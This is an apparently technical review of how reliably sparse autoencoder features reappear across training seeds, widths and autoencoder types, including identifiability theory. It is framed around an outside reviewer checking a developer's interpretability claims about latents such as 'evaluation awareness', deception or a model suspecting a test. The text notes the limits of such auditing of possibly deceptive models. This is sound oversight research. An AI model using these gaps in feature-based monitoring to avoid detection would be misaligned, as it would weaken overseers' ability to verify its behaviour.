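Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK dictionaries with different seeds on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. (An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token on its own.) Each had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of the latents had a match in the other dictionary under the strict rule, which requires both the encoder and decoder vectors to match. For dictionaries with 131,000 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model about fifty times larger, the figure was 30%.

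They then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

That is far more than we would expect if all latents were equally likely to reappear. If each had a 42% chance in every new run, only about 1.3% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. So a large group of latents must almost never reappear. If we set their chance to zero, the other 65% would have to reappear about 65% of the time to give the overall 42%. Paulo and Belrose also found that the unmatched share fell slowly as they added dictionaries, and that a curve levelling off above zero fitted the data much better than one falling to zero.

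These percentages are less precise than they look. EleutherAI, the research group that developed Pythia, put the shared portion at 53% under the same rule in an earlier post on what appears to be the same experiment. In that post, the unmatched share fell to 35% with a third dictionary, whereas in the later paper it took nine dictionaries to reach that level.

Many of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then asked a model to use the explanation to pick out the passages that activate the latent. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing, since half of the passages activated the latent. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865, but its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words,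 and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Another latent responded to definite articles and other common words in legal and formal text. Its explanation scored 0.91, but its partner responded mostly to punctuation and short connecting words, and their cosine similarity was 0.27.

Paulo and Belrose chose these pairs for their contrast, and latents that reappeared in more runs tended to have better explanations. Still, a latent can have a clear and accurate label and be missing from a dictionary trained with another seed. A developer's published labels and top examples are therefore weak evidence that a reviewer will find the same latent.

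The overlap fell as the dictionaries got wider and as k increased, and it rose with longer training. It was fairly constant across the model's middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. In EleutherAI's widest dictionaries, with 131,000 latents, over 30% of latents had no agreed partner even without a cosine threshold, because matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave different partners.

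### Measuring the chance for each latent

With only two dictionaries, a latent either has a match or doesn't, which says little about its chance of reappearing in a third. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 in order to estimate that chance for each latent. All were TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents and k = 64, trained on a billion tokens of activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. The activations came from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. For each latent i in one dictionary, the estimated reappearance probability is

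p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95

where Xᵢ is the number of other dictionaries that contain a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7. With 95 comparisons, the standard error of this estimate is at most about 0.05.

The mean estimate was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its estimate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. They found that 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The remaining 38% must have averaged above 0.6 for the overall mean to be 0.75. A reviewer who trained one new dictionary would, on average, miss a latent in this group more than a third of the time, even if the two training runs differed only in their seed.

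The mean of 75% is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because it is the share of latents we would expect to match in a single new dictionary. The 52% is much stricter, because it counts only latents that matched in at least 91 of the other 95 dictionaries.

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. With longer training, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising by smaller and smaller amounts. A reviewer therefore can't expect to recover every latent by training for longer.

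They also trained dictionaries of several widths on other layers and models. Each figure below compares two dictionaries of equal width, so when the width increases, it increases for both.

| Model and layer | Unstable, 16K latents | Stable, 16K | Unstable, 65K latents | Stable, 65K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 33.9% | 8.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 48.4% | 4.0% | 43.3% |
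| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 42.1% | 4.9% | 63.4% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 51.3% | 46.8% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 56.3% | 2.4% | 48.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 68.1% | 2.0% | 50.9% |

Paulo and Belrose's finding that wider dictionaries overlap less doesn't hold in every case. In Pythia, widening made the latents much less stable in layer 7 but more stable in layer 4. In Gemma, a Google model, the share of stable latents fell, but hardly any latents became unstable. A reviewer would have trouble using these results to predict the reappearance rate for a new model and layer, and would do better to measure it by training several dictionaries.

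### Which latents come back

Stable latents fire more often than unstable ones. In the main GPT-2 experiment, they were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18%. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in TopK dictionaries for Pythia 160M. Matched pairs that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.84 for pairs that fired between about 54 and 1,200 times per million and 0.96 for the most frequent pairs. Similarity varied widely among the rarest pairs, though, so some rare latents did have close matches.

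How often a latent fires is only a rough guide to whether it will reappear. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents with no match in any other dictionary included the rarest ones, but also many that fired more often than the typical latent with a match in all eight dictionaries.

Stable and unstable latents also differ in what they respond to. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model explain the latents and found that unstable ones mostly responded to spelling, such as words starting with "Div" or the letters "Tro" at the start of a word. Stable ones more often responded to a phrase such as "so as to", to reflexive pronouns, or to words expressing uncertainty. Among latents whose explanations scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. Given only 100 labelled explanations,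 GPT-5 classified 100 new ones as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared how much the two groups matter to the model by removing random sets of latents from each. They measured explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures, and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token when it ran on the reconstruction. For every stable latent they removed from one copy of the dictionary, they removed four unstable ones from another. Given the average firing rates, this removed more activity from the unstable group (4 × 0.18% = 0.72% of tokens, against 0.44%). Removing the stable latents still worsened both measures much more, perhaps partly because stable latents more often reach high values when they fire.

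It is hard to say whether a latent like "strategic manipulation" would be stable or unstable. Its meaning is broad and has little to do with spelling, which is more typical of stable latents, but it should be rare in ordinary text, which is more typical of unstable ones. None of these experiments separately measured how often latents for deception, security bypass or similar concepts reappear. The small average effect of unstable latents is not very reassuring, because a latent that hardly affects the prediction of web text could still matter in the few episodes where it fires.

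### The number of active latents

Lim and colleagues trained three TopK dictionaries at each of three values of k, on a billion tokens of activations from Pythia 70M. Each dictionary had 8,192 latents. They counted a latent as stable if it had a decoder match in both other dictionaries.

The stable share was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same trend over a narrower range, with the stable share falling from 62% at k = 32 to 50% at k = 80.

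Part of the collapse at k = 256 comes from dead latents, which never fire. They made up 69% of those dictionaries, compared with 1.4% at k = 128. Even among the latents that did fire, only about 16% were stable. Pythia 70M has 512 activations per token at this layer, so a dictionary with k = 256 uses one active latent for every two activations. That is hardly sparse, and a developer would be unlikely to choose it. The 3% figure is better read as a warning about badly chosen settings than as an estimate of what a competent reviewer would find.

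Dead latents complicate comparisons between papers because some researchers include them in the total and others don't. The 3% figure covers all latents, while the 16% figure covers only those that fire. Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as alive only if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors exceeds 0.1. For a disputed feature, the rate among active latents is more relevant, since a developer would have no reason to report a latent that never fires.

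At k = 64, the stable share was 67% for Pythia 160M, 56% for Pythia 410M and 57% for GPT-2. The last two had half as much training, so their lower shares aren't evidence that larger models are less stable. Training length had a large effect in Pythia 70M, where the stable share was 15% after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Those two figures exclude dead or very rare latents and those that matched in only one of the two other dictionaries.

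### Stability and reconstruction in different types of autoencoder

Dictionaries of the older type, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, reappear much more reliably in most of these experiments. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each:

| Type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
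| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about the same number of active latents (62 and 64), the ReLU dictionary had almost no unstable latents, but it left 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK. Most developers would consider that a serious loss, because studying the latents can't reveal anything the reconstruction leaves out.

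The ReLU dictionary with 91 active latents reconstructed about as well as the TopK dictionary with 32, but was more stable (76% against 62%). So a developer who wants the stability of a ReLU dictionary can give up either some reconstruction quality or some sparsity.

The trade-off isn't strict, however. The larger JumpReLU dictionary explained exactly as much variance as TopK with k = 80 and had a third as many unstable latents, with only slightly more latents active per token. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of k, fell between TopK and ReLU on both measures. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a whole batch instead of for each token, gave nearly the same results as TopK.

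Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between ReLU dictionaries than between TopK ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on 50 million tokens with others trained on 500 million and found a similar ordering. Under the strict rule, 47% of the ReLU latents had a match, compared with 29% of the BatchTopK latents.

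ReLU dictionaries were known to be stable across seeds before most of these studies. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that ReLU dictionaries trained on GPT-2 with different seeds learned similar features. Paulo and Belrose suggest that earlier studies found high similarity between ReLU dictionaries partly because the dictionaries were smaller. That explanation seems weak here, since Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 latents, about 26,000 of which stayed alive.

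But an L1 penalty doesn't guarantee stability. Braun and colleagues also trained dictionaries with the same penalty to preserve the model's final output, without training them to reconstruct the layer's activations, and these dictionaries differed greatly from seed to seed. Even when two latents' vectors match, the latents may have different effects. Li found many such pairs in image-model dictionaries that also used ReLU and an L1 penalty.

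A reviewer therefore needs to know the type of autoencoder to estimate how often a feature should reappear. Anthropic did not state the type in the Mythos Preview system card.

### Why the published figures disagree

Song and colleagues argue from their results that high consistency is achievable, whereas Paulo and Belrose conclude that sparse autoencoders don't uncover a universal set of features. Their measurements for TopK dictionaries differ less than their conclusions do.

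| Study | Model and activations | Latents | Training tokens | Quantity reported | TopK result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP output | 32,768 | 8 billion | Share with an encoder and decoder match in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | 1 billion | Mean chance of a decoder match in another run | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, residual stream | 8,192 | 1 billion | Share with a decoder match in both other runs | 64% |
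| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, residual stream | 16,384 | 500 million | Mean cosine of one-to-one pairs | 0.82 |

"Stable" means different things in the second and third rows. A latent with a reappearance probability p of 0.75 would match in both of two other runs 56% of the time, so Lim and colleagues would often call it stable, while Gerasimov and colleagues never would. We can also convert the mean of p into the share of latents that match in both of two new runs. That share is the mean of p², so if the mean of p is 0.75, it must lie between 0.75² = 0.56 and 0.75. Lim and colleagues' results at k = 64, from 56% to 67%, fall within or at the edge of that range.

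Song and colleagues' average cosine of 0.82 is consistent with these results. In Lim and colleagues' dictionaries for Pythia 160M, the best matches had an average cosine of 0.80, and 67% of latents were stable. We would therefore expect an average of about 0.8 from a dictionary in which roughly a third of the latents do not reappear every time. Song and colleagues' breakdown by cosine is also consistent with this. About 83% of their matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, and a language model rated the explanations of those pairs as very similar (8.3 out of 10 on average). The other 17% had average ratings between 1.7 and 4.1, depending on the cosine.

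They also chose their settings to favour consistency. For each type of autoencoder, they tried several levels of sparsity and reported the one with the highest consistency score. For TopK on Pythia, that was k = 20, the smallest value they tried. This is a legitimate way to show what is possible, but a developer who tuned for reconstruction would probably have chosen a larger k and got a lower score.

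Paulo and Belrose's 42% is still low by comparison, especially since Lim and colleagues used the same model. The stricter rule, the much wider dictionary and the different activations could each explain some of the gap. No experiment has changed these one at a time between the two set-ups, so how much each contributes is unknown.

The results for ReLU dictionaries are harder to reconcile. Song and colleagues found them the least consistent of seven types, while Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite. In Song and colleagues' tests, ReLU dictionaries had an average cosine of 0.47 on Pythia 160M and 0.57 on Gemma 2 2B, where TopK dictionaries scored 0.79.

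Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries had a lower average score partly because they contained many latents that rarely or never fired, and these matched poorly. The strength of the L1 penalty may matter as well. On Pythia, the best ReLU score came at the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have done better. Ghosh and colleagues used the same range of penalties on Gemma, and at the weakest, about 1,290 of the dictionary's 16,384 latents were active on each token. Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries had 62 and 91 active latents per token. Because ReLU dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty can differ this much in sparsity, a ranking of dictionary types from one study may not apply to another.

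Song and colleagues also tested the two types on artificial data with 16 known features. TopK recovered them with an average cosine of 0.97 and ReLU with 0.63. However, Song and colleagues set k for TopK to the true number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. The features could also take negative values, which ReLU latents can't, so the test may have put ReLU at a disadvantage it wouldn't have on a language model.

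The ranking also depends on the model. JumpReLU was nearly as inconsistent as ReLU on Pythia, with a score of 0.49, but ranked second on Gemma, with 0.74.

### Conditions that a reviewer could not copy

Most of these rates come from unusually favourable conditions. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. This isolates the effect of the seed, but Lim and colleagues point out that a shared order probably makes dictionaries easier to match, and they didn't test different orders. A reviewer would rarely know the order of a developer's training data, and often wouldn't have the data at all. For an otherwise similar pair of dictionaries, the published rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

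Sharing a seed could inflate the match rate even more. Paulo and Belrose learned from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped other researchers match latents between adjacent layers in that collection. A reviewer who used the developer's training code with its default seed could get an inflated match rate for the same reason.

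The models were also small. The largest in any of these seed comparisons was Llama 3.1 8B, and none was a frontier model of the kind described in Anthropic's system cards. The results don't settle whether stability rises or falls with model size. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, features reappeared least often in Llama, but its dictionaries were also four times as wide as the main Pythia ones. Gemma 2 2B had fewer unstable latents than the much smaller GPT-2 in most of Gerasimov and colleagues' comparisons.

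## Why do dictionaries that reconstruct equally well contain different features?

The training objective scores a dictionary on how well it rebuilds activations from a few latents. If one dictionary scored better than all others, and training always found it, every seed would give the same features. Different seeds give different features because many dictionaries score about equally well, because training stops short of the best one, or both. The cause matters to a reviewer because a developer's latent might be one of several equally good ways to describe the same activations, or it might be a real feature that the second run failed to learn.

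### When the data determine the dictionary

A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the objective determine it completely, apart from the order and scale of its vectors. Order and scale don't matter here because the numbering of latents is arbitrary, and doubling a decoder vector while halving its latent's values leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

The classical condition for identifiability uses a quantity called the spark. The spark of a dictionary D is the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent, meaning that they add up to zero when multiplied by suitable nonzero weights. The toy dictionary of five latents from the first section has a spark of 3. No two of its vectors are parallel, but "code" is (1, 0, 0), "French" is (0, 1, 0) and "legal text" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0), so

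−0.6 × code + 0.8 × French − legal text = 0

A list of latent values is m-sparse if at most m of them are nonzero. Two different m-sparse lists can never produce the same activations if

spark(D) > 2m

To see why, suppose two different lists of this kind produced the same activations. Their difference would have at most 2m nonzero values, and the decoder would map it to zero. Some set of at most 2m decoder vectors would then be linearly dependent, which the condition rules out.

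The toy dictionary fails this test for m = 2, which requires a spark of at least 5. The activations (0, 0.8, 0) could come from "French" at 0.8, or from "legal text" at 1 and "code" at 0.6. Both reconstructions are exact, so we can't tell from the activations which one is right.

In a space with d dimensions, any d + 1 vectors are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1. Random directions almost always reach that maximum. For GPT-2, with d = 768, the maximum is 769, and a dictionary with k = 64 only needs a spark above 128. But a trained dictionary can have a much lower spark, because the spark is the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of vectors. Three decoder vectors in one plane are enough to reduce it to 3, however well the thousands of others are spread out.

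Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, note that computing the spark is NP-hard and so impractical for large dictionaries. A common substitute is the largest cosine between any two decoder vectors, ignoring its sign. A standard result guarantees that the values of m active features are unique if this cosine is below 1/(2m − 1), which is 0.008 for m = 64. With 16,384 vectors in 768 dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.035, so no dictionary of that size can meet this condition. The values may still be unique, but this result can't guarantee it.

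So far we have assumed that the dictionary is known and only the latent values are unknown. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the same spark condition also makes the dictionary unique, given enough suitable examples. When m = 1, each example is a multiple of a single decoder vector, so one example per latent reveals every direction. For larger m, one version of their theorem uses m + 1 random examples for every possible set of m active latents. With 16,384 latents and m = 64, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ such sets, whereas the main GPT-2 dictionaries in the previous section were trained on a billion tokens. Fewer examples may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

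Song and colleagues apply this theory to an idealised TopK autoencoder. They assume that exactly k latents are active, that reconstruction error is almost zero on data that include a sufficient set of examples, and that the encoder reverses the decoder. The encoder must therefore recover any k-sparse list of values from the activations the decoder builds from it. This last assumption implies the spark condition, because the encoder returns only one list for given activations, so two different k-sparse lists cannot produce the same activations. Under these assumptions, any two TopK autoencoders trained on the same data learn the same dictionary up to order and scale.

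### How real training departs from these assumptions

TopK limits the number of active latents to k, but a token's activation isn't necessarily a sum of k features. One token may involve 20 properties and another 200, so an autoencoder with k = 64 has more latents than it needs for the first and too few for the second.

The reconstruction error is also far from zero. The TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 with k = 64 left 10.8% of the variance unexplained, and two dictionaries can have the same total error while missing different parts of the activations. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the disagreement between two runs shrinks to zero as the error does. This is a reason to want a smaller error, but it doesn't tell us how much disagreement to expect at 10.8%.

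One of their conditions is that no two latents always occur together. Suppose a model has one feature for reading a grading script and another for suspecting a test, and both appear in exactly the same passages with equal strength. The activations then contain only the sum of the two directions. A dictionary could represent that sum with one latent or divide it between two in any number of ways, and more data of the same kind wouldn't separate the original directions.

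Less extreme overlap can also prevent a dictionary from keeping features separate. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that the best dictionary under an L1 penalty must satisfy, without assuming that the data came from a true set of sparse features. Two latents whose decoder vectors point in similar directions generally violate those conditions if at least one is always active. As predicted, small dictionaries trained on artificial data kept such features separate only when the conditions held.

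Finally, the theorems describe the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. Dorrell shows that an idealised version of the problem becomes convex, so that every local optimum is global, if the dictionary has at least N(N + 1)/2 latents for N data points. For a billion tokens, that is about 5 × 10¹⁷ latents. This guarantee does not apply at any practical width, and different starting weights can lead to different local optima.

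A dictionary may also have fewer latents than the model has features. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries with 80 latents on artificial data made from 800 features. The dictionaries had an average cosine of 0.75 with the true features they were matched to, but only 0.60 with one another. When some groups of features were more common, those groups received more than their share of latents. In one setting, a group that was twice as common received about 2.5 times as many. This helps explain why rare latents reappear less often. The dictionary doesn't have room for all the rare features, and each run learns a different selection of them.

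### Several features in one plane

The simplest failure of identifiability occurs when part of a model's activation can point anywhere in a plane. Suppose a dictionary trained with one seed has three latents for that plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and a dictionary trained with another seed has three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can rebuild any vector in the plane exactly, using at most two latents with positive values. For example, the first dictionary represents the unit vector at 0° with its 0° latent at a value of 1, while the second uses the sum of its 60° and 300° latents, each at a value of 1.

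Every latent's closest partner in the other dictionary has a cosine similarity of 0.5 (an angle of 60°), so none of them match at the usual threshold. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so that measure can't be used to choose between them.

Sparsity can sometimes favour one of two dictionaries that reconstruct equally well. If the activations in this plane point only at 0°, 120° or 240°, the first dictionary needs one latent per token and the second needs two. An L1 penalty would favour the first, since its total activation is half as large. TopK favours neither as long as both fit within the k allowed latents. This may partly explain why ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty were more stable in some of the experiments described earlier. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly suggest that extra constraints reduce the number of nearly equivalent solutions.

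A test of the mechanism used artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions spread over the whole space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each example was the sum of eight features, all with the same strength. TopK dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the 80 spread-out features almost perfectly, with reappearance probabilities near 1, compared with about 0.25 for the 20 in the plane. Other choices of sparsity and subspace dimension gave the same pattern.

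This shows that crowding into a plane is enough to make latents unstable, but rotation within the plane probably isn't the only cause. A random direction in a plane has a 25% chance of having a cosine of at least 0.7 with a given direction. With five random directions, the chance that at least one does is 77%. If the second dictionary had spread 20 latents over the plane, nearly every latent from the first would have had a match under the nearest-neighbour rule. Many of the latents must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane. Three latents are enough to cover a plane, so the rest may have been free to represent mixtures with other features.

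Gerasimov and colleagues also checked whether the 20 true features could still be found in the data. They took examples in which exactly one unstable latent was active and subtracted everything the dictionary attributed to the other latents. Each remainder should be close to one of the true features. They sorted the remainders into 20 clusters and used the cluster centres as decoder vectors, which were much closer to the true directions than the trained ones. So the data contained information about the individual features that the trained latents did not capture. The method relied on knowing the number of features, which nobody knows for a real model.

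The evidence for this mechanism is less direct in GPT-2. The unstable latents were somewhat more concentrated than the stable ones, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the total, compared with about 80%. The subspace that best described the unstable latents in one dictionary also described those in the other dictionaries well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their decoder vectors worked almost as well on a dictionary from another seed. Unstable latents therefore tend to appear in the same region of activation space across dictionaries, even though their individual directions change.

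But that region has at least 450 dimensions, far more than a plane's two. Vectors spread evenly over it could easily have a spark above 128, so its size alone wouldn't make combinations of 64 latents ambiguous. The explanation would work as it does in the artificial test only if the region contained smaller crowded groups, and these measurements don't identify any. Gerasimov and colleagues present the mechanism as one source of instability and acknowledge that they haven't shown it accounts for every unstable latent.

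### Concepts that form a curve or surface

One reason to expect small crowded groups in language models is that some concepts vary continuously or in a cycle. A model may represent such a concept with a curve or surface, called a manifold, instead of a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found several manifolds in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, including a loop for the days of the week and a curved surface for colours. When they moved the activations gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the position along the curve.

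A dictionary can represent a manifold in two ways. A small fixed group of latents can span the space that contains it, with their relative values giving the position. Alternatively, each latent can respond to one stretch of the manifold, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. They trained five types of autoencoder on Llama and found a mixture of the two. Reconstructing a manifold well took many more latents than it had dimensions, and individual latents covered overlapping stretches. For the manifold of calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that responded to the last digit, firing once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

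Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can explain why dictionaries differ between seeds. There are many ways to divide a curve into stretches, and none has to be better than the others. One run might learn a latent for each day of the week, while another learns one for the weekend and several for overlapping groups of weekdays. The argument is plausible, but their main experiments compare autoencoder types and sparsity levels, not seeds, so they don't show how much of the instability comes from manifolds.

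Tiling could also produce misleading matches. Suppose seven latents are evenly spaced around a flat circle, and a second run learns the same arrangement shifted by half a step. Each latent is 26° from the nearest latent in the other run, a cosine of 0.90. A reviewer who compared only the decoder vectors would count the two as a match, even though one may respond mainly to Wednesday and the other to both Wednesday and Thursday.

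Decoder cosines also don't reliably show which latents belong to the same manifold. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to group latents for days, colours and temperature, cosine similarity failed to separate the three concepts. Measures of which latents tend to fire together, or tend not to, worked much better. They used one of these measures to find a previously unknown manifold for degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing. A developer's "uncertainty" latent might cover only part of such a manifold, and a reviewer's dictionary could divide the manifold at different points.

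### Is the encoder too weak?

The difficulty may lie in the data or the training objective, as explained above. It may also be that the right dictionary exists but the encoder is too simple to find it.

Finding the best sparse values for a token is a search problem, because whether one latent should be active depends on which others are. A standard encoder computes every value in a single pass instead of searching. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return optimal sparse values for every activation.

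*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that no single-pass encoder of this kind can recover every sparse list when there are more latents than dimensions. This is a worst-case result, so such an encoder may still recover most of the lists that occur in practice.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that helps distinguish the encoder's errors from a lack of identifiability. Three features point in directions 120° apart in a plane, and their true values are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder vectors equal the decoder vectors, and there is no bias.

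| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Rebuilds the activations exactly? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True values | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | yes |
| Sparsest exact values | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | yes |
| Single-pass encoder | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | no |

The three directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every value leaves the activations unchanged, and no encoder could distinguish the true values from the sparser ones in the second row. A better encoder could find the second row, but the simple one returns only 0.3 for the first feature and misses the second. Cui and colleagues prove that their idealised autoencoder recovers all features when the features are so rare that two are almost never active together, in which case neither problem arises.

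Errors in the encoder's latent values could also lead to an inconsistent dictionary, because training uses those values to update the decoder vectors. Choi and colleagues tested this by removing the encoder and calculating the values separately for each input throughout training. On artificial data, their method recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including several where standard autoencoders failed.

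On activations from four real models, the average cosine between seeds was 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average of six other types of autoencoder but only 1.9% above the best of them. The method also included other changes. On Pythia 160M, calculating the values separately for each input without those changes gave a cosine of 0.29, and most latents were dead. Correcting the values for shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty raised the cosine to 0.84. So accurate values seem to matter, but replacing the encoder wasn't enough to provide them.

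Nelson and colleagues kept the encoder but let it revise its values over five steps. The table compares the single-step and five-step versions. Overlap is the number of latents active in both dictionaries, after matching, divided by the number active in at least one.

| Data | Encoder | Reconstruction error | Decoder cosine between seeds | Overlap of active latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
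| Artificial, random directions | One step | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| Artificial, random directions | Five steps | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia 160M | One step | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Pythia 160M | Five steps | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On the artificial data, the stronger encoder removed almost all the disagreement. On Pythia and the vision model DINOv2, it reconstructed the activations better, but the dictionaries agreed less. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle is optimisation, meaning that training doesn't reach the best solution. The results would also make sense if real activations had no unique sparse description. A more flexible encoder could then find more good solutions, and training runs with different seeds could reach different ones.

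Another of their tests suggests that the simple encoder isn't the main source of disagreement between seeds in real models. They replaced the trained dictionaries' encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm that chooses latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error. On artificial data, this usually increased the agreement between seeds about which latents were active, in one case from 0.487 to 0.914. On Pythia and DINOv2, it reduced the agreement for all four types of autoencoder they tried. Matching pursuit isn't guaranteed to find the best values either, but if the simple encoder were the main problem, a more careful search should have helped at least some of the time.

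### What each explanation leaves to confirm

If the dictionary is too narrow, an unmatched latent may represent a real feature that the second run had no room for. We would then expect rare latents to be less stable and the second dictionary to contain nothing similar to the unmatched ones. Rare latents are generally less stable, but Paulo and Belrose also found many fairly common latents with no match in any other dictionary. If this explanation is correct, there is a definite fact to confirm, and some other run should be able to find the feature.

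If the dictionaries differ because the encoder is weak, there is still a definite fact about which features the model has, and a better method should make dictionaries trained from different seeds agree. Better methods do this on artificial data, which is generated from a true dictionary. The evidence on real activations is mixed, so the encoder probably explains only part of the disagreement.

If the features share a plane or a manifold, the second dictionary should contain related latents that together cover the developer's direction. Li tried to rebuild unmatched latents from weighted sums of latents in a second dictionary but rarely succeeded, which counts somewhat against this explanation. The result isn't decisive, partly because Li used image models. Also, the latents in the plane example's two dictionaries switch on and off at different angles, so a sum with fixed weights would reproduce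 them only roughly.

The plane example shows why a shared subspace makes a developer's claim harder to interpret. Suppose the developer's "evaluation awareness" latent points at 0° and the reviewer's dictionary has latents at 60° and 300°. When the reviewer's two latents fire equally on a token, the activation points at 0°, so the reviewer can confirm the direction the developer reported. But neither dictionary shows that 0° has a special role in the model, since a different seed would have divided the plane differently.

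The reviewer could get better evidence by adding vectors of equal length at many angles in the plane and measuring how much each one changes the model's behaviour. A sharp peak at 0° would suggest that the model uses the direction of the developer's latent. If the effect changed gradually with the angle, a claim about the plane or curve as a whole would be better.

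## What changes when the reviewer's dictionary has another size or other training data?

Most of the experiments so far compared dictionaries that differed only in their seed. A reviewer's dictionary will usually differ from the developer's in width and training data too, if only because developers rarely publish either. These differences affect which latents a dictionary contains, so the reviewer may find no match for a feature that both dictionaries capture.

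### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a wider dictionary has several specific latents where a narrower one has a single general latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from Bricken and colleagues (2023). A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three, one firing on letters, one on digits and one on encoded text. A reviewer who found these three latents could still recognise the original feature, because together they cover the same material.

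Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied it in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using a property with a known answer, the first letter of a word. They examined the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations, and its weights give a direction for that property.

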